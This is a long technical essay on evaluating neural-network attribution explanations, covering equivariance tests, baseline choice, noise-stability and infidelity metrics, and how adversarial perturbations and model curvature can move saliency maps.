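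Feature ablation, the method from the four-pixel example, replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value. With a baseline of (0, 0, 2, 0) instead of zeros, the map for the original image would be (0, 4, −3, 0) and the map for the image shifted right would be (0, 0, 0, 1). After we shift the first map right, the similarity between the two maps is −0.6. A baseline of zeros avoids this problem because shifting doesn't change it. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that such a baseline guarantees equivariance for feature ablation and Integrated Gradients, as long as the model is invariant and the change only rearranges the input values.

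Gradient Shap and feature permutation use random baselines, which have no such symmetry. In five failures the paper illustrates with clothing images, the similarity between Gradient Shap's aligned maps ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. But a random baseline also makes the maps vary between runs, so they might have differed even if the image had not moved. Running the method twice on the unshifted image would show how much of the failure comes from the shift.

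The failures also varied by data type. On molecules, only Gradient Shap fell short, partly because several other methods cannot handle molecules with different numbers of atoms. On point clouds, feature permutation fell short too, as did SimplEx and both concept detectors on an earlier layer.

Attribution maps did noticeably worse on the photographs, where the models are only approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested the STL10 network on photographs from another dataset, where equivariance scores were 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLift and 0.81 for Gradient Shap. Influence Functions and TracIn still scored 0.99 for invariance. During training, the network's predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance.

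This can happen because a tiny change in a model's output can come with a large change in its slope. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000x₁) to the four-pixel model, where x₁ is the first pixel, changes the output by at most 0.01 but can change the slope for that pixel by as much as 10. Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model to keep a high score. That expectation seems too strong for gradients, because a gradient that left out the ripple would be wrong.

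An explanation can also get a high equivariance score without using any information about the model. A copy of the image's brightness moves exactly with every shift, so it scores 1, as does a map with the same value everywhere. A round blob in the centre scores 1 for quarter turns and reflections. These null baselines reach the maximum score, so the test can identify a bad method but can't show that a method is faithful.

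### Repairing a failure by averaging

If an explanation should be invariant but isn't, one can average it over the whole symmetry group:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ over g in G of e(gx)

Averaging a concept detector's output over every shifted version of an image gives the same result whichever version we start with, because the same versions always go into the average. If the detector finds the concept in three of four versions, the average is 0.75 for all four. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this averaging with concept detectors on heartbeats and clothing images. The invariance score rose as they included more shifts and reached 1 with all of them. They still prefer methods that are invariant by design, because the average describes a whole set of equivalent inputs and doesn't correct the explanation for any one of them.

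Their formula would ruin an attribution map. The four shifted maps in the first example average to (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25), which is perfectly invariant but no longer shows where anything is. For maps, one has to undo each shift before averaging:

e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ over g in G of g⁻¹ e(gx)

where g⁻¹ is the change that reverses g. With the lopsided baseline (0, 0, 2, 0), this gives (−1, 3, 0, −1) for the original image, and the map now moves correctly with every shift. But it still gives negative attribution to two black pixels and none to the third pixel, because it has only spread the strange baseline evenly over the image. Averaging repaired the equivariance score without making the baseline any more sensible.

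Recent work applies this kind of averaging to vision transformers, which typically cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Shifting the image by 8 pixels changes what falls in each patch, and this can leave a grid pattern in the attribution map. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) computes maps for 50 slightly transformed and noisy copies of an image, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, and turns each map back before averaging. In one example, the averaged map stays consistent after a small rotation and shift, while two other methods' maps change. However, the paper's main measurements cover localisation and pixel deletion, so they give little direct evidence about equivariance.

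*Playing the network backward* (2026) borrows the technique, using rotations of up to 10 degrees, small shifts and mirror images. It does not claim exactness because these changes do not form a group. Two 10-degree rotations make a 20-degree rotation, which is outside the set, so the averages for an image and its rotated copy include different versions of the image.

Another approach is to design the attribution rule so that it needs no averaging. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) prove that their version of LRP is equivariant if every layer's output moves with the input. Swin, a widely used vision transformer, doesn't meet that condition, because it processes patches in windows seven patches wide but merges them in pairs, and the two grids rarely line up after a shift. On a trained Swin, HiLRP's maps still had a rank correlation of about 0.90 after selected shifts,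 compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The correlation was lower when the shift changed the model's internal features more, as one would expect from a faithful method.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) changes the model instead, rewarding it during training for relying on corresponding evidence before and after a transformation. This may well produce a better classifier, but equivariance would then be a poor independent test of its explanations.

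### Shifting the brightness instead of the position

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a different kind of shift, in which every pixel stays in place but its value changes by a constant. They trained one network on handwritten digits with brightness coded from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0, changing only the bias terms in the first layer:

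b₂ = b₁ − w · m

Here, b₁ and b₂ are a neuron's biases in the two networks, w is its weight vector, and m is the shift in the input. The new bias cancels the shift, so the networks give identical outputs for every digit. No pixel moves, so the attribution maps can be compared pixel by pixel. Kindermans and colleagues argue that these maps should be identical too.

For example, suppose the first network takes a single pixel as input and has a weight of 2 and no bias, so a brightness of 0.9 gives an output of 1.8. In the second coding the same brightness is −0.1, so the second network, with the same weight, needs a bias of 2 to give the same output. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but the gradient multiplied by the input is 1.8 in the first and −0.2 in the second.

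Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test. Gradient times input and LRP failed, as did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. Integrated Gradients passed with a black-image baseline, because black changes from 0 to −1 along with the digits. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it was averaging.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant brightness, and Integrated Gradients failed with the black baseline too. They also used a drawing of a cat to compute a shift that would make gradient times input produce the cat. Even with the shift limited to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible, several methods' explanations of the digit visibly contained a cat. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

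### Is the test judging the method or the reference point?

Zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. The attribution of 1.8 is correct relative to black, and −0.2 is correct relative to white. On this view, the two maps differ because they use different reference colors, much as Integrated Gradients gave two correct results for x₁x₂ with two baselines.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) states the underlying principle that a feature's units and zero point should not affect its attribution, so a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) specifies that the input, the baseline and the model must all change units together. Integrated Gradients then gives the same result, because the shift changes neither the distance from the baseline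 to the input nor the model's slopes along the path between them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved this for a family of methods that includes the one behind Integrated Gradients. Even adding the checkerboard to the input would leave the attributions unchanged if one also added it to the baseline.

The reply is right about the mathematics of Integrated Gradients, but the method has no rule for choosing a baseline, so users must still pick one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that each baseline assumes something different about what it means for a feature to be missing. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a bad choice is harder to notice in sound or text, where it would not show up as a recognisable image such as a cat. Gradient times input is riskier still, because its reference point is always zero and users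 may not realise that it has one. Normalising the data to cancel the shift would fix many of these failures, but Kindermans and colleagues note that it wouldn't protect against every transformation.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of quality. The two networks differ only in their biases, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that input gradients can stay the same no matter how much some biases change. Even guided backpropagation passed, despite failing the weight-randomisation test.

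*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's parameters. It rewrites a network's weights without changing its function and checks whether conclusions based on the parameter gradients, such as which weights to prune, stay the same.

### Why moving the camera is harder

A shift with wraparound only rearranges the pixels, so shifting back restores the image exactly. An ordinary shift pushes a strip of the image off one edge, so Crabbé and van der Schaar add a border of 10 black pixels to the clothing images. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the software has to blend their values. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid the resulting artefacts by testing only quarter turns and reflections on the photographs.

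When a photographer walks around a motorbike, one side disappears and the other comes into view. No rule can compute the second photograph from the first, because two motorbikes could look identical from the left while only one has a sidecar on the right. There is therefore no g to apply to the attribution map in the equivariance formula, and no g⁻¹ to undo the change when averaging. The model's output may also change for good reason, because some views contain less evidence than others.

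The difficulty comes from hidden surfaces, so it does not affect every camera movement or all 3D data. Turning the camera about the axis of its lens only rotates the picture. Rotating a point cloud that covers the whole object moves every point but hides none, so the rotation is exactly reversible.

For photographs, the mesh in *Escaping Plato's Cave* partly substitutes for g. But a part that appears in only one photograph has no match in the other, so a correctly placed concept can look inconsistent.

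## Random noise: local Lipschitz, max-sensitivity and relative stability

Faint noise leaves every pixel or column visible and in place, so researchers can compare the explanations of the original and noisy inputs entry by entry. They still have to choose how much noise to add and what to divide the change in the explanation by, and either choice can alter which method looks most stable.

### Change per unit of noise

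Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and take the largest ratio they can find nearby:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

- x is the input and e(x) is its explanation.
- x′ is a neighbouring input. In their experiments, no feature of x′ differs from x by more than 0.1.
- ‖·‖₂ is the L2 length, the square root of the sum of squares.

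A function is locally Lipschitz if this ratio stays below some fixed number around each point, so L(x) is called a local Lipschitz estimate. It compares x only with its neighbours because very different loan applicants need not get similar explanations.

The ratio can get large even for the lender's simple model from the first section, f = max(x₁, x₂). The gradient is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). The explanations are 1.41 apart and the inputs 0.0141 apart, so the ratio is 100. The output is 1.00 at both points, and both gradients are correct, as they were for Ana and Ben.

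Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME, SHAP and five other methods, mostly gradient-based. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, LIME and SHAP were stable with a linear classifier, but their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points with a small neural network. On handwritten digits, small perturbations affected all seven methods, and LIME the most. They blame LIME's use of whole image patches, only a few of which get any attribution. They conclude that methods that probe the model with altered inputs are less stable than gradient methods.

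That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison was slightly uneven. The search for the worst neighbour could try 200 candidates for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower, so it probably understates their instability. Variation between runs has the opposite effect, because the formula divides it by the distance to the neighbour. If LIME's coefficients differ by 0.05 between two runs on the same input, a neighbour 0.001 away gives a ratio of 50 from that variation alone.

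The ratio also depends on the scale of the attributions, since multiplying them all by ten makes it ten times larger. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the scores only to compare methods.

### Max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and measure only how far the explanation moves:

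SENS(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

They call this max-sensitivity, where r is the noise radius. They drop the division because the gradients of many networks jump, as the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) does, which leaves the ratio with no upper limit. The nearest input to (1.00, 0.99) with a flipped gradient is only half as far away as (0.99, 1.00), so the largest ratio there is 200. At (1.000, 0.999) it is 2,000. Max-sensitivity is 1.41 at both points if the radius is large enough to reach the flip.

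Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from 50 random neighbours within radius r = 0.1. They first scale every explanation to length 1, so the score runs from 0 to 2 and the original size of the attributions doesn't affect it. Fifty random neighbours will seldom include the one whose explanation changes most, so the estimate is normally lower than the true maximum. Finding that maximum requires a deliberate search.

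### When smoothing helps

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. When the input moves slightly, the copies still cover mostly the same region, so the average changes little. Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the noisy copies. Smoothing can still make an explanation less stable if the input lies in a stable region next to a sensitive one, because some of the noisy copies fall in the sensitive region.

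To check whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful, they define infidelity:

INFD(x) = average over I of ( I · e(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

I is a change to the input, usually a substantial one. The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. The best infidelity score is zero. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise describes infidelity as the gap between predicted and observed changes.

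For the lender's model at (1.00, 0.99), suppose we raise or lower one input by 0.2. If x₁ falls by 0.2, the gradient (1, 0) predicts a drop of 0.2, but the output falls by only 0.01 because x₂ then determines it. Over the four possible changes, the gradient's infidelity is 0.018. The smoothed explanation (0.53, 0.47) halves this to 0.009. But if the changes are only 0.005, the gradient is exactly right and the smoothed explanation is slightly wrong.

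Yeh and colleagues prove an upper bound for the smoothed explanation:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity before smoothing

The average is over the same cloud of neighbours. C₁ is small when the model's response to I varies little across the cloud relative to the size of the explanations' errors. C₂ is small when those errors point in different directions, so that averaging cancels them. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, smoothing cannot raise the average infidelity as long as C₂ is at most 0.6. The theorem's stated condition is C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the bound is positive, and so can apply, only when C₁ is below 1/4.

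The experiments mostly agree with this. In the table, each arrow goes from the original explanation to the version smoothed with SmoothGrad. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both versions are also multiplied by the pixel values.

| Images | Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
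| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Smoothing never raised infidelity, but it could make an explanation much more stable while making it hardly any more faithful. On ImageNet, it halved max-sensitivity and barely changed infidelity.

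When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Choosing the radius by stability alone would therefore lead to too much smoothing. The same is true of Carla's loan explanation. With changes of 0.2, her gradient has an infidelity of 0, and smoothing with the very wide noise raises it to about 0.009.

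Yeh and colleagues also computed the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity when the perturbation I blanks out a square patch of the image. On the digits, it had the lowest max-sensitivity of all the explanations in the same comparison. On ImageNet, it had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. Its low infidelity is expected because the method optimises infidelity directly, but the ImageNet result shows that ranking explanations by stability can put the most faithful one last.

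A small test with 16 people points the same way. They looked at explanations and guessed whether a classifier relied on a picture or on its caption. They guessed correctly 47% of the time with the plain gradient and 50% with the smoothed gradient. Neither is better than chance, although smoothing had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. With the explanation that had the lowest infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. That explanation had a built-in advantage, because the changes used to compute it removed exactly the half of the image with the picture or the half with the caption.

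### Should a faithful explanation be stable?

The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) changes abruptly because the model itself switches from one input to the other. *ExSum* (2022) argues that "robustness generally conflicts with correctness". Its example is a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above a threshold. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use completely different features. A correct explanation should report those different features, even though the inputs are almost identical.

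This is a serious objection to treating every unstable explanation as a bad one. But *ExSum* also accepts that people find such a model harder to understand, and counts stability as part of being understandable. A loan officer may need to know that the model switches abruptly, and a single gradient doesn't show that.

Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much more than the model does, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. One of their examples is a function of two inputs, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (20, 11.9) the gradient with respect to b is zero, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient is correct at that point but describes the function badly a short distance away. High instability is therefore better evidence that an explanation holds only over a short range than that it is wrong.

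Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, discuss the same ambiguity for explanations that name the smallest change that would alter a decision. They imagine three neighbouring inputs with very different explanations. One pair of explanations differs because the inputs are closest to different parts of the decision boundary, and another pair differs because the classifier itself seems erratic. The local Lipschitz score is high in both cases, although the explanation method is not clearly at fault in either.

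They also point out the opposite failure, in which a method returns the same explanation for every input. If a lender told every applicant "half debt, half missed payments", the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity would both be 0, which is the best possible score and also the null baseline for both measures.

### Comparing the explanation with the model

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* addresses the first of these problems by allowing an explanation to change when the model's behaviour does. In its example, a small neural network assigns every noisy copy of one input to the same class, but some copies produce hidden-layer values that look more like those of the other class. The network may be reaching the same answer in a different way for those copies, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

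The paper defines three scores, all with the same numerator:

- Relative input stability: max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ ÷ max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)
- Relative representation stability: max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ ÷ max(‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖, ε)
- Relative output stability: max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ ÷ max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε)

h(x) is the list of values in a hidden layer, and z(x) is the model's raw output before it becomes a probability. The fractions inside the bars are percentage changes, one for each entry. The small constant ε keeps the denominator above zero. The scores use only neighbours with the same predicted class as x. Despite the names, a higher score means a less stable explanation.

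The researchers tested the scores on three datasets. German Credit covers 1,000 bank clients, COMPAS covers 18,876 criminal defendants, and Adult covers 48,842 people whose income the model classifies as above or below $50,000. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, then made 50 noisy copies of each of 100 test cases. They compared seven attribution methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and, as a control, random numbers.

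No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output scores, with an average lead of 12.7% according to the paper. However, SmoothGrad and the test both used a noise setting of 0.05, so SmoothGrad had already averaged over roughly the neighbourhood that the test sampled. A test with wider noise would show whether its lead depends on that match.

The input score was lower than the other two for every method, but this means little because each score has a different denominator. The output score also depends on the scale of the model's raw outputs. Doubling them halves a gradient's output score without changing the predicted classes or the gradient's percentage changes.

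### The reply applied to the max example

The lender's model gives the same output at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), so the pair passes the same-prediction condition. The gradient for x₁ changes by 100%, while the percentage change for x₂ is undefined because its attribution starts at 0.

Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help much. If the explanation changes from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.99), the numerator is about 98, and nearly all of it comes from the attribution that started at 0.01. If it changes from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.001, 0.999), the numerator is about 998. The two cases are practically the same to a loan officer, but the second scores about ten times worse. Most features in a large table or image have attributions close to zero, so the least important features can dominate the score.

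The denominator of the input score has the same problem, because many columns in these datasets are yes-or-no features coded as 1 or 0, and the percentage change from 0 is undefined.

Dividing by the length of the whole list is better than dividing entry by entry. The paper's proof linking the input and representation scores works only with this version, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses it for the input score. For the lender's model, the numerator is then 1.41 and the input score is 141.

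The output doesn't change, so the denominator of the output score is just ε. The score is about 1,400 if ε is 0.001 and about 14,000 if ε is 0.0001. Dividing by the change in output was supposed to avoid penalising explanations that change with the model, but here it penalises two correct gradients even more heavily, by an amount that depends on an arbitrary constant.

The representation score can do better. A small network could compute the maximum from two hidden values, x₁ − x₂ and x₂, by replacing the first with 0 if it is negative and then adding the second. The hidden values are (0.01, 0.99) for the first input and (−0.01, 1.00) for the second. The score compares them entry by entry, and the first value changes by 200%, so the denominator is 2 and the score is only 0.71. The flip in the gradient now counts as justified, because the network really did switch from returning x₁ to returning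 x₂.

But if we divide the hidden values by the length of the whole list too, the denominator falls to about 0.02 and the score rises to 63. The reply therefore works in this example only because one hidden value is close to zero. That is partly reasonable, since this kind of unit switches on or off at zero. However, a hidden unit with no effect on the output could also pass through zero, which would lower the score of an unstable explanation just as easily.

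A constant explainer gets a perfect score on all three measures, even when the model's behaviour changes completely, because the change in its explanation is always 0. To catch it, a measure would also have to penalise explanations that stay the same when they should change.

### How much noise?

Studies that all use a noise radius of 0.1 may be testing very different amounts of noise, because the inputs can have different scales. That radius is a tenth of the range for debt scaled from 0 to 1, but negligible for income in dollars. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, it is about 25 of 255 brightness levels, three times the limit that Hoffmann and colleagues used when they moved a prototype from a bird's head to its stomach.

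The radius can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an applicant has debt of 1.00 and missed payments of 0.85. The table shows the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient and of SmoothGrad with a noise standard deviation of 0.1:

| Largest change to each input | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.70 |

With the smaller radius, missed payments can never exceed debt, so the gradient stays at (1, 0). SmoothGrad is less stable because its noisy copies already cross the point where the gradient switches. With the larger radius, the gradient can flip completely, while SmoothGrad changes only gradually. Both rankings are correct, and which to use depends on how wrong the applicant's figures could realistically be.

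Real data shows the same kind of reversal. *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, the study of attacks on networked devices, takes unusual care to keep its noise realistic. Besides accepting only copies that barely change the prediction, it keeps every altered value non-negative and within the range of nearly all the validation data. It uses one explanation method, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, to explain several models. The table gives the median drift in the attributions, a normalised L1 distance:

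| Noise, as a share of the interquartile range | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 2% | 0.076 | 0.067 |

The decision tree's explanations drift less at the two lower noise levels and more at the highest. If the study had reported only one level, readers could have reached either conclusion, depending on the level.

The choice between median and mean matters just as much. At 1% noise, the decision tree has the lower median drift, but its mean drift per record is 0.162, compared with 0.097 for the random forest. The tree's explanations are very stable for benign traffic, with a mean drift of 0.046, but much less stable for attacks, where it is 0.279. The median barely reflects those large changes. Since a security analyst would most want explanations for attacks, the mean is probably more useful here, and separate figures for each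 class are better still.

The choice of distance changes the result again. Measured by median rank correlation, the random forest is more stable at all three noise levels. At two of them its attribution values drift more, but the order of its features changes less.

Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who reports an attribution should also report its assumptions, including the distribution of any perturbations it uses. The same applies to stability scores, which are hard to interpret without the noise distribution and radius, the units of the features, the filter on predictions and the averaging method. Reporting several radii, as *Beyond Detection Accuracy* does, also shows whether a ranking depends on the radius.

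### How the distance measure changes the ranking

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* introduces ERIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that spreads credit more evenly over the pixels. The paper reports all three noise scores on photographs, using 50 random perturbations per image with a radius of 0.1. These are its results for two of the scores with a ResNet101 network. A lower score means a more stable attribution. IDGI, Blur IG and Guided IG are also variants of Integrated Gradients.

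| Method | Max-sensitivity | Rank | Relative input stability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 2 | 18.7 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 3 | 102.3 | 6 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 4 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 5 | 88.4 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 6 | 30.3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad ranks third on max-sensitivity but last on relative input stability, although both measures use the same kind of noise. The likely reason is that its maps are small, because many of the noisy gradients it averages cancel. This paper's formula for max-sensitivity does not scale explanations to length 1, so a method with small attributions automatically gets a good score. Relative input stability divides by the length of the map, so a small map gets a higher score, which means it is rated less stable.

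The same effect probably accounts for much of ERIG's advantage. ERIG is about 8,000 times more stable than Integrated Gradients on max-sensitivity, but 28 times more stable on relative input stability. The second figure gives a fairer idea of the improvement and is still impressive. When the researchers combined each of the five methods with SmoothGrad on a ViT-Base network, the ERIG version had the best max-sensitivity but the worst relative input stability.

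The paper's third score, the local Lipschitz estimate, adds almost no information beyond max-sensitivity here. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 numbers, and uniform noise of up to 0.1 on that many numbers has an L2 length of almost exactly 22.4 every time. The local Lipschitz estimate is therefore max-sensitivity divided by 22.4, and this holds for all six published ResNet101 scores. Agreement between the two measures on which method is most stable is not independent evidence.

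### Cost, and what lower noise can hide

Noise tests are slow because every altered copy needs its own explanation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses 200 steps to compute one map, so 100 images with 50 copies each take a million forward and backward passes through the network. The time also depends on the model. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, explaining 5,000 network records took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost and 701 seconds for the random forest, both of which are tree ensembles. At those speeds, explaining all 5,000 records plus five noisy copies of each would take about nine seconds for XGBoost and 70 minutes for the random forest.

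The ERIG researchers measure how grainy a single attribution map is, as a substitute that takes less computation. One of their two measures applies a small filter that detects abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting ranking of methods is similar to the max-sensitivity ranking, but the researchers warn that less noise and more stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

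Their own experiments show why the warning is needed. ERIG has a temperature setting that controls how evenly it spreads the credit. As they raised the temperature, the maps became steadily less noisy, but faithfulness and the match with the object's outline peaked at a temperature of around 3 and then declined. At very high temperatures, every pixel gets nearly the same attribution, so the map has almost no noise. The researchers avoided this problem by considering all of the measures when they chose the temperature.

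Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, try to predict instability before computing any explanation. They estimate the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having seen too little similar data, for example by measuring how much the trees of a random forest disagree. They then test how stable the ranking of features is under noise, missing values and values shuffled between records. Across four tabular datasets and five kinds of model, explanations were much less stable for inputs with high uncertainty.

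Explanations for those inputs were also less faithful. This weakens the argument that unstable explanations usually reflect sharp changes in the model's behaviour accurately, although that could still be true in any particular case. A test set with many unusual inputs would also lower every method's average stability score, so scores from different test sets are not directly comparable.

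## Worst-case perturbations: how far an explanation can be moved

An explanation can stay stable under thousands of random perturbations and still change completely under a single deliberately chosen one. Suppose a model takes a 100 by 100 pixel image and outputs the average brightness of the top half or the bottom half, whichever is higher. In one image, the top half averages 0.60 and the bottom half 0.58. The output is 0.60, and the gradient is nonzero only for pixels in the top half.

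If we change every pixel at random by +0.021 or −0.021, about 5 of 255 brightness levels, the changes nearly cancel, and the gap of 0.02 between the two halves' average brightnesses typically changes by only 0.0004. Reversing the gap would take a fluctuation of nearly 50 standard deviations, so random sampling would never find a case. But if we brighten every pixel in the bottom half by 0.021, its average rises to 0.601 and the whole attribution map moves to the bottom half, although the output changes by only 0.001.

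Max-sensitivity estimated from random neighbours would be 0 for this image, while the true maximum is 1.41. The gap between typical and worst cases tends to grow with the number of inputs, because random changes to a sum grow with the square root of the number of terms, while changes that all push the same way grow in proportion to the number of terms. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph with equal weights, changes that all push the same way have 388 times the effect of random ones.

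### How far the maps moved

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes in real photographs. No pixel could change by more than a fixed amount, and the predicted class had to stay the same. They measured the change in the attribution map by top-k overlap (with k set to 1,000 pixels), rank correlation, and the shift of the centre of mass, which is the average pixel position weighted by attribution score. In the two-halves example, the top-k overlap would be 0 and the centre of mass would move 50 pixels down.

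The experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small image network. It tested three explanation methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. After random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, the 1,000 pixels ranked most important overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30%. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%. Changes chosen to alter the explanation reduced both overlap and rank correlation much more than random changes did. Integrated Gradients was the most stable of the three methods.

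Despite the low overlap, the random changes hardly altered the overall shape of the maps. Gradient maps are speckled, so if a thousand isolated bright pixels each move over by one, the overlap can fall to 0 while the map looks the same. A solid patch of 1,000 pixels would lose only about 3% from the same shift. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the centre of mass agreed best with how different the maps looked. But this measure also misses some changes, since the centre of mass doesn't move if attribution spreads from the middle of an image equally to both sides.

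The contrast between random and chosen changes is clearest for influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training examples that affected it most. On 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, random changes of about 10 brightness levels lowered the average rank correlation with the original ranking only to 0.8. Changes of 8 levels chosen to disrupt the ranking left it essentially uncorrelated with the original, and only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

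An explanation can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. For 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the explanation fastest with the one that changes the prediction fastest. The two directions tended to be nearly at right angles, so a step along the first barely affects the prediction.

The researchers trace the problem to the network because both gradients are correct, as Ana's and Ben's were. Sarpong and Commey list adversarial manipulation among the failures that often come from an explanation method's own mathematical choices. Both accounts can be true, because the network's slope does change, and a method that reports the slope at a single point passes all of that change on to the user.

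### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an explanation can be changed to match almost any chosen target. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its attribution map matched that of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the list of class probabilities typically changed by about 0.001. Keeping the probabilities nearly constant is stricter than keeping only the class, because the model's confidence can fall without changing the class.

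They explain this using the set of all inputs that get the same output. For a model with two inputs, this set is a contour line, like a line of equal height on a hiking map. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. Its direction stays the same along a straight contour but changes quickly around a tight bend. Moving a distance of 1 along a circular contour turns the gradient by about 6 degrees if the radius is 10, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 1.

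The lender's model takes the larger of debt and missed payments, so its contour for a risk of 0.50 bends abruptly at a right-angled corner, with Ana and Ben on either side. Networks built from ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have many such corners.

Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

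A large β gives almost the original corner, and a small β rounds it off. For a softplus network, they prove that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

- p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output.
- h is the gradient scaled to length 1.
- λ_max is the strongest curvature of the same-output surface in the neighbourhood.
- d is the distance between the inputs along that surface.
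- C is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

Halving β therefore halves the limit on how far the gradient can turn. The proof also requires that the gradient not be too close to zero nearby. The bound uses the distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so two nearly identical photographs can still have very different maps. The bound is also only an upper limit. For the original ReLU network, β is effectively infinite, so the bound allows any change.

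### What smoothing costs

We can smooth the lender's model in the same way, because the larger of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). Carla still has debt of 0.9 and missed payments of 0.1.

| β | Distance between Ana's and Ben's gradients | Carla's gradient | Risk the smoothed model gives Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.92 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.56 |
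| 1 | 0.01 | (0.69, 0.31) | 1.19 |
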